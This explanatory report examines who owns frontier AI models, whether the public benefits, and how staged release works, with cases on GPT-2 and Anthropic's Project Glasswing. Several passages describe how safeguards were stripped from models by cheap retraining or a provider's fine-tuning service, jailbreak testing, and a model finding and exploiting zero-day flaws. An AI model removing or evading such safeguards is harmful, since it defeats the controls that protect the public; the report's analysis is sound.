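# Whether advanced AI built by a few will benefit the public, and how staged release decides who gets access

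## How frontier models are built, owned and released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models write and test software, answer questions in most fields, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build them, and in 2026 these companies and the US government increasingly decided who could use a new model, when, and in what form.

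Lawmakers have tried to define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). In the US, Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call this measure coarse, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation. A computation threshold is easy to check before training begins, but tests of what a model can do are the better guide to whether it is a frontier model.

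### Why so few companies can build one

A language model is a very large mathematical function containing adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In the main phase of training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of text, compare its prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on examples of good behaviour and on tasks where a correct result earns a reward.

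By a common rule of thumb, the main phase of training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and sustains perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. One such chip would need almost 8,000 years, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. Running the finished model costs money too. Each token of an answer takes about two operations per parameter, so every extra user adds far more to the demand for chips and electricity than a user of ordinary software does. A developer short of chips has to ration use or raise the price.

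Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has taken on roughly $900 billion in multi-year commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it, and a newcomer would have to do the same, raising comparable money for a product that did not yet exist. Even established firms were losing money in mid-2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Besides chips, large technology companies have the advantage of the training data they hold and their commercial means of bringing a system to customers, as Solaiman (2023) notes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

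### Who owns the leading developers

At the end of 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot follow some months behind, mostly with models that anyone can download.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta are both publicly listed. Both pay for AI out of large advertising businesses, and their founders keep voting control through shares that carry ten votes each. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

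OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, its business has been a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholder returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls it. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, plus a warrant for more if the company reached a set valuation, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation*. The Foundation's legal rights matter more than its stake for decisions about release. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that followed the restructuring, interprets the final terms as letting the nonprofit halt a model's release and giving the nonprofit's board the sole right to appoint the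 company's directors. OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready for a listing in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation and has been publicly listed since November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the sale, describes a single special share that belongs to a company of the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent, and Anthropic warns in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote,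 a line that Lichtenberg quotes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

The general vote, however, fills only three of the board's seven seats, so the founders do not control the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects the other four directors. The trust has places for five trustees, one of which was vacant when the company filed its prospectus, and the sitting trustees choose new members. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, is also a trustee. An outside investor, however large, cannot seat a director if both the founders and the trustees object.

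These companies also have financial ties to one another. Google competes with Anthropic and supplies it with computing capacity. By Zinner's account of the prospectus, Google also owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic, and Amazon owns 14.6 percent. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI, bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, as did the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Broadcom sells equipment to Anthropic, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. Neither the shares in the private sale nor the Amazon and Google holdings carry general voting rights. If the suppliers have any leverage, it comes from contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it misses rent payments. Zinner cautions that having such rights is not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

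### From the end of training to public use

After training, a model's first users are usually the developer's own staff, who may use it to write code or run experiments while colleagues are still testing it. A company's use of a model for its own work is called internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

Testing covers danger as well as ordinary performance. Staff and outside evaluators assess whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and testers known as red-teamers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have each published a framework for acting on the results. Toh and Jain note that if a model crosses a certain level of capability, the developer must apply stronger security and tighter controls on deployment.

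The developer also adds safeguards to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. Some change the weights, such as further training that teaches the model to refuse. Others operate outside the model, such as a separate program that screens requests and answers, and staff who watch accounts for signs of abuse. A limited preview often follows, in which selected customers, researchers or government agencies use the model and report faults. On general release, anyone with an account can use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to it. Some developers then publish the weights, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model.

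Few models go through these steps in order. A developer can skip the preview, send a model back for more training, or keep it in-house permanently. The developer can also keep changing the safeguards long after release, as long as the model still runs on the developer's own servers.

### The range of release options

Solaiman, who worked at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, arranged these choices on a six-level gradient, drawing on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

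| Level | What users can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See, at most, the results the developer chooses to show | All control; even the model's existence may be secret |
| Gradual or staged release | More at each stage, as the version or the audience grows | Time to study harms, and the option of stopping before the next stage |
| Hosted access | Type requests into a website or app and read the answers | The weights, and the power to watch use and block users |
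| Cloud or API access | Build products on the model, test it systematically, sometimes train it further | The same powers, plus limits on the number of requests |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model on their own hardware, and strip out its safeguards | Components it has withheld, such as the training data |
| Fully open | All of that, and also inspect the data and code behind the model | No control over existing copies |

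Google's image generator Imagen was fully closed when Solaiman wrote. Midjourney offered hosted access to its image model through a chat service, and OpenAI first offered its language model GPT-3 through an API. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers developed in the open, is at the open end of the range.

Staged release fits this scale awkwardly because, unlike the other five levels, it describes how access changes over time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and the model ended up downloadable. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 moved from hosted access to an API after seven months. Gating, which means admitting only selected users, can also apply at more than one level. A developer can gate a website, an API or a download, though gating works worst for downloads because any recipient can pass the file on. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable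 Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

Releasing a model more openly makes outside audits and research easier, but it also makes misuse harder to control. Solaiman found that developers increasingly closed or limited their language models after GPT-2, and that large companies' most powerful models tended to be closed. Her data end in 2022, but Anthropic and OpenAI still keep their frontier models' weights private.

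### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the rationale for the middle of that range. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model through controlled interactions but does not give them what they would need to build an altered copy. The developer must control who may use the model, for what purpose and how much. A developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis, for example, could vet users and turn away anyone with that purpose instead of removing medicine from the training data. The developer must also control modification and reproduction, because a user who can change the model can undo the other controls. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable Meta model, using less than $200 worth of computing.

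Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that model weights, like other software, are both information people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer that shares only some of the information has no good stopping point, because users get either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. Microsoft researchers faced this problem in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users either could not run it or found replacement code online and could use it without limits.

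Access through an interface avoids the dilemma by letting people use some of a model's capabilities without giving them the model itself. With GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case, and it could block customers who broke the rules. Shevlane also foresaw different tiers of access for different kinds of users. Most importantly, the developer can withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, which nobody can do once the model's files are on thousands of computers.

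That arrangement has drawbacks for users. Someone who builds a business on a hosted model can lose that business when the provider changes its terms, and the provider may see every request, as Commey points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The protection is also incomplete. Toh and Jain describe researchers who removed a closed model's safeguards through the provider's own service for further training, although a provider can at least detect such an attack and cut off the attacker.

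Structured access also lets a company that profits from selling access decide who gets what. Shevlane responds to this objection by arguing that publishing a model lets each user do as they please with it but gives nobody a say over what others do. To spread the power to set the rules, governments or independent bodies would have to decide the terms of access, much as the state forbids shops to sell alcohol to minors. He also doubts that open publication would mainly help the weak, since putting handcuffs on general sale does not spread the power of arrest, and employees cannot use workplace surveillance software on their bosses.

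The handcuffs comparison suits tools that rely on legal authority or a large store of data. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because a tenant can use one to prepare a legal defence and a small firm can use one to find weaknesses in its own code. Shevlane's reply about rules also depends on an outside body governing access. Without one, as Solaiman warns, a developer that chooses who gets access is making decisions that concentrate power.

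Anthropic and OpenAI, the market's closest rivals, both say they serve a public purpose. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2026 that AI should be broadly distributed and that a handful of companies or governments should not control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Whether the public will benefit from models that so few companies own is a separate question. The answer depends partly on how giving some people a model earlier, or a more capable version of it, affects both them and everyone else.

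## What it means for the public to benefit

A person can benefit from AI by using it, by receiving income or cheaper goods it makes possible, by having a say in how others build and use it, or by being protected from its harms. People often promise several of these at once. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted "the benefits of, access to, and governance of" artificial general intelligence to be widely and fairly shared, a line that Seger, Ovadya and colleagues quote in *Democratising AI* (2023). A company could fulfill one part of that promise without fulfilling the others.

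### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger and colleagues identified four things AI companies meant by democratising the technology. They meant helping more people use AI, helping more people take part in building it, spreading the profits, or sharing its governance, which is influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is built, used and shared. These meanings overlap with the four senses of benefit but do not match them exactly.

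| Sense of benefit | Nearest meaning in Seger and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | Use, and part of development | Development also includes studying a model and building on it |
| Receiving income or cheaper goods | Profits | Profits are what AI's builders earn; people can also gain from lower prices, a new medicine or a scientific result |
| Having a say | Governance, and part of development | People who help design a model shape it without any formal vote |
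| Protection from harm | None | Seger and colleagues treat harm as a reason to restrict use or development |

Protection should be considered separately because AI can harm people who never use it. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients suffer even if they have never used a chatbot. Protection can also conflict with use. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from running one, and someone could easily use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. If vetted researchers run the system and anyone who needs the resulting medicines can get them, the public gets the goods and the protection without using the system.

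Seger and colleagues put governance first among their four meanings. They argue that wider access and wider profit-sharing can each do good or harm, so whether either is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it affects. Those people's decision therefore comes before any particular access policy. If they choose to restrict a model, as democracies restrict some medicines, restriction is the democratic outcome. On this view, someone who only means that a product is available to everyone should say "broad accessibility" instead.

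This argument establishes what should be called "democratic", but not that every benefit depends on having a say. A new cancer drug helps a patient even if nobody voted on the research behind it. The practical reason to want a say is that people without one cannot defend their other benefits when an owner decides to withdraw them. People can also have more or less of a say. Seger and colleagues point out that open consultations attract volunteers, who can only weakly claim to speak for everyone else. They see more promise in assemblies whose members are chosen by lot to mirror the population and who question experts before deciding. Meta has run such deliberations on a nearly global scale. But a company that convenes an assembly can still ignore its advice unless it has bound itself beforehand to follow it.

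### When one benefit comes without the others

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood set. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes where the prime numbers fall. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to any large number x stays within roughly √x · log x of a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that he found it with an unreleased research version of Claude.

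Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a further check of all 175,187 files on computers at the University of Waterloo, and he has posted the scripts so that anyone can repeat it. People can confirm the result without using the unreleased model or trusting Anthropic. Many theorems that number theorists had proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold outright.

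So the result is public, but almost no one has access to the tool that produced it. The result is also hard to understand, and for now most mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with help from Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, but the 22 November draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

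Outsiders also could not choose what the model worked on. In August, Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. An unreleased research version failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. A mathematician elsewhere with a different problem, or a hospital with a puzzling disease, could not ask it a question.

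A free chatbot lets people put their own questions to a model. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that by February 2026 about half of US adults used AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them every day. Seger and colleagues note that such tools can help someone with little formal education write an official complaint. But the provider decides which model answers, what it refuses to do and how many questions a free user may ask. Users have no vote on these decisions, though they can put some pressure on the provider by switching to a rival if its model is about as good.

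A cash dividend paid for by AI companies would provide income even to people who never use a computer. But it would give them no influence over what the models do, and a later government could cut the payment. Nearly seven in ten Americans support the broader idea of making these companies share their wealth, according to *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026).

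Even a model that is free to download may be of little use. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), asked what it would take for an AI system to qualify as a digital public good, a certified category of open software, data and content. No AI system had qualified. Tshilidzi Marwala, the university's rector, explains in the foreword that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes who benefits from it. A village clinic gains nothing from the right to copy a model if the chips, data and skilled staff needed to use it are all in another country.

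### The optimistic argument in four premises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes one of the best-known cases for optimism. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and create "a world of abundance and empowerment". Getting from there to the conclusion that the public will benefit takes four premises:

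1. AI will produce large gains.
2. Those gains will reach most people.
3. Those who control AI will keep offering it widely, or others will make them do so.
4. The public will keep enough power to correct them.

Amodei is most confident about the gains, but he says even these depend on people using AI carefully. The same essay warns of loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. The argument works only if the gains are still large after subtracting such harms.

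Amodei is less sure about power. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power" in AI, and that it had come about "almost by accident". *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January, questioned whether social and political systems are mature enough to handle what AI will make possible, according to Kahn (2026). His September essay says that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

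Marwala accepts that AI could be enormously useful but doubts that its benefits will spread on their own. He warns that AI could become "another advantage concentrated in the hands of the few", and thinks the outcome depends less on what the technology can do than on how people govern it. Seger and colleagues worry about the quality of decisions as well as how the gains are divided. They argue that when a few companies compete fiercely and answer to nobody, some will take reckless risks that could harm everyone else. They compare this with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which they attribute largely to cost-cutting at BP. The comparison supports their fear of commercial pressure, but US regulators were overseeing BP's drilling at the time. Critics who want outside control over AI companies therefore also have to explain how to make it effective.

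An argument with four premises is weaker than any one of them. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. The conclusion is more likely than that, because the public can gain in some ways even if a premise fails. A company could keep its best model to itself and sell the medicines the model designs. If the profits went to a few owners, voters could tax those profits. But voters can do that only while they have the power to, so the fourth premise safeguards the second and third. If the fourth fails, the public has to rely on the owners' goodwill or self-interest.

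Each premise needs different evidence. Test scores and proofs show what a model can do, but showing large gains would require comparing health, output or scientific progress with what would have happened without AI. The Riemann proof is strong evidence about mathematics but much weaker evidence about medicine. Computers checked the proof in about a day, whereas researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see what happens to patients. Any estimate of the gains should also count losses from accidents and attacks.

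Wages, prices and living standards show whether gains reach most people. Those of people in the middle and at the bottom matter most, because an average can rise while most people are no better off. Figures on who uses AI are a partial guide. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey the progressive policy group ran with the pollster Ipsos, found that 54 percent of white-collar workers and 21 percent of blue-collar workers in the US used AI at work at least monthly. But workers who use AI may not gain from it, because their employers may keep the proceeds.

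The third premise depends on what companies release, how soon, at what price and with what limits. It also depends on whether competition or law would stop them from withdrawing what they release. Statements of intent are weak evidence because a company gives nothing up by making them. It would be better evidence if a company released a valuable model when it could have profited more by keeping it. According to Mills, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI have debated reserving future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did that, the premise would be false for those models, although customers might still buy products made with them.

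Evidence about the public's power is the hardest to gather. The best evidence would be cases in which a court, regulator or legislature made a developer act against its interests despite its resistance. It would also help to know whether officials can find out what developers are doing without relying on the developers' own accounts. But past cases may be a poor guide if developers become much richer or governments come to depend on their models.

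### Whom people expect to gain

Surveys can show which claims about AI's benefits people doubt, though not who will actually benefit. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the most detailed comparison of expert and public views. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024, recruiting the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Among the experts, 76 percent expected AI to benefit them personally and 15 percent expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24 percent expected benefit, 43 percent expected harm, and a third were unsure. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a good effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

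Experts may be more hopeful because they understand the technology better, or because they earn their living from it. Pew's data cannot separate the two explanations, though one result suggests that where experts work may affect their views. Among experts at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Male experts were also more likely than female experts to expect to benefit personally (81 percent versus 64 percent). The sample represents only the experts who replied.

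Americans viewed AI no more favorably in 2026 than in 2024, despite two more years of progress. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five randomly sampled US surveys from 2026 and found more negative than positive views in every one. In Pew's June survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, compared with 51 and 11 percent in 2024. Most of the decline since 2021, when the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one, came before 2024.

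People are more positive about AI's effect on their own lives than on society, at least when pollsters ask about the present. In an October poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society, but 50 percent called it good for them personally and 49 percent bad, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The 50 percent can't be compared directly with the 24 percent who expected personal benefit in a 2024 Pew Research Center poll, because Pew asked about the future and a third of its respondents said they were unsure, whereas almost everyone in the October poll picked a side. When Pew asked in February 2026 about the next 20 years, more people expected a negative than a positive effect on themselves.

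Much of the doubt is about who will get the gains. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of more than 7,300 US adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. When Groundwork Collaborative asked workers who would benefit from widespread use of AI at work, 51 percent said only or mostly business owners and executives. Six percent said only or mostly workers, and one in seven said nobody.

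Experts and the public agree most closely about control. In Pew's 2024 surveys, 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Majorities of both groups had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively or that companies would act responsibly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that by early 2026, 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If majorities that large ask for regulation for years without getting it, that will be evidence against the premise that the public can correct those who control AI.

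## Releasing a model in stages

Developers that plan to offer a model widely often use a staged release, giving it to successively larger groups or in successively more capable versions. They can learn something at each stage and still stop before the next.

A developer can release a weaker version of a model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. It can give the full model to a few users first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Or it can release the model to everyone with some functions blocked and restore them later. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most biology and chemistry questions instead. Anthropic admitted that the block was too broad and hoped to narrow it soon.

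All of these approaches can leave risks undetected. Researchers who study a small model may miss dangers that appear only in the large one. Hand-picked users rarely try to attack anyone, so a developer that watches them learns little about how criminals would use the model. While a function is blocked, nobody finds out what people would do with it.

Developers stage some releases because they lack computing capacity, not because the model is dangerous. Anthropic included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks, and planned to charge subscribers extra after that until it had enough capacity to include the model again.

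Staged release lets a developer learn from outside use, which it can't do if it delays the model for everyone. It also includes plans to widen access, unlike a permanent restriction, in which some people have the model and the developer plans no further step. People still waiting can't easily tell a permanent restriction from a slow staged release. A published date for the next stage would help them, as would a published test that the safeguards must pass first. Solaiman defines staged release as running over a "predetermined amount of time", but she found no standard length. She noted that serious research into a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

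Developers change their release plans as they go. OpenAI and Anthropic both began by withholding their models with no promise of general release, and both changed course within months. A leak can cut a staged release short, as happened with Stable Diffusion. A developer can also make the restrictions permanent by putting off the last stage indefinitely.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt with a page of plausible prose, though this often took a few tries, and the text sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people might use it to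 mass-produce misleading news, spam, abuse and impersonations. OpenAI published only the smallest version, without the training data or training code. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the seven people who wrote the post.

At that point OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, it changed its position and began to publish larger and larger versions, calling this "staged release".

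| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model about this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

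Between releases, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under agreements with OpenAI. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI saw the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same.

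OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, and concluded that this was too low for the detector to work alone. The arithmetic supports that conclusion. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written, and the detector catches 95 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of human articles. Only about 16 percent of the articles it flags will be machine-written. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. With that accuracy on both human and machine-written articles, 91 percent of flagged articles would be machine-written.

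To look for misuse, OpenAI staff watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it. These people showed little technical understanding, and most of the discussion seemed to be prompted by the publicity around OpenAI's own announcement. The researchers acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing.

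These results may mean that staging gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely. Before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, students at Brown University published a similar model and other developers released larger ones, yet OpenAI's monitoring still found no misuse. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had conceded that secrecy no longer worked, because anyone motivated enough could replicate the model.

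Critics had objected from the start. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, described the announcement as the end of the company's "love affair with open source". The same magazine published a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

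### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

While OpenAI had worried about what people might do with GPT-2, Anthropic had test results showing what Claude Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to make sure the model would not damage the company's own systems. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

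Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic would instead give it to selected defenders, so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for handling dangerous models, did not require this decision.

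In the announcement, Anthropic named eleven outside partners. Seven were large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Broadcom), and two were security firms, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and people who maintain open-source software could apply. In June, after working with the US government and the existing partners, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

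Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity and had to share what they learned with one another as far as they could. Partners that joined in June also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. It also promised a public report within 90 days and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners were at first under confidentiality agreements, but in May Anthropic let them publish what they found, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

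Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Open-source software fared worse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Timing explains some of the gap, since developers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. But many maintainers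 are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

The backlog remained in late summer, almost five months into the project, when Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of 26,153 findings, fewer than 10 percent had reached a maintainer. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. Garrity, whose employer sells data on vulnerabilities, also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90 percent of checked findings were real, because withdrawn and duplicate reports outnumbered maintainers' fixes. That comparison is weak evidence, since most reports were still open and a bad report may take less time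 to withdraw than a good one takes to fix. His figures on severity and the backlog are harder to dismiss.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. If he were right about the model, there would have been little reason to withhold it. Mozilla's results suggest he was wrong, although its staff may also have searched harder the second time. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. This supports the case for caution, but the test measured attacking rather than finding flaws, which was Schneier's subject.

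Wider access came sooner than Anthropic had suggested. On 2 June it wrote that no developer, to its knowledge, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards it called robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months had passed since the company judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic may have finished its testing in that last week, and it had set the filters to block too much rather than too little. Still, outsiders had no published test for judging whether the safeguards had become good enough. A US government order soon took the new models offline, and they returned around the start of July.

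Glasswing partners moved to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity blocks. In October Anthropic let security teams apply for one of three levels of access. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still offers Mythos models only to vetted organisations, so it has not yet reached the last stage of releasing those capabilities to the public.

### What staging needs in order to work

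Supporters of staged release expect developers to find a model's flaws while few people are exposed to them. This works only if early users look for the flaws that matter and the developer is willing to delay the next stage until it has fixed them. Glasswing partners had agreed to use the model for defence, so they were badly placed to discover whether a criminal could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic relied on other testers for that. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. The UK institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Staging is most valuable when tests like these are unreliable, because a developer that could measure every danger in advance would learn little from a trial on real users.

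Supporters also expect defenders to use the time to prepare. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A defender-first window, when selected defenders have a model before the public does, helps only if they can repair enough software before attackers catch up. Users then have to install the repairs, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw in the old version. So far, organisations with paid staff who fix their own code have done better. Anthropic's customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale, while volunteers were struggling with the flaws Mythos Preview had found. For open-source software, money for maintainers might have helped more than a longer head start.

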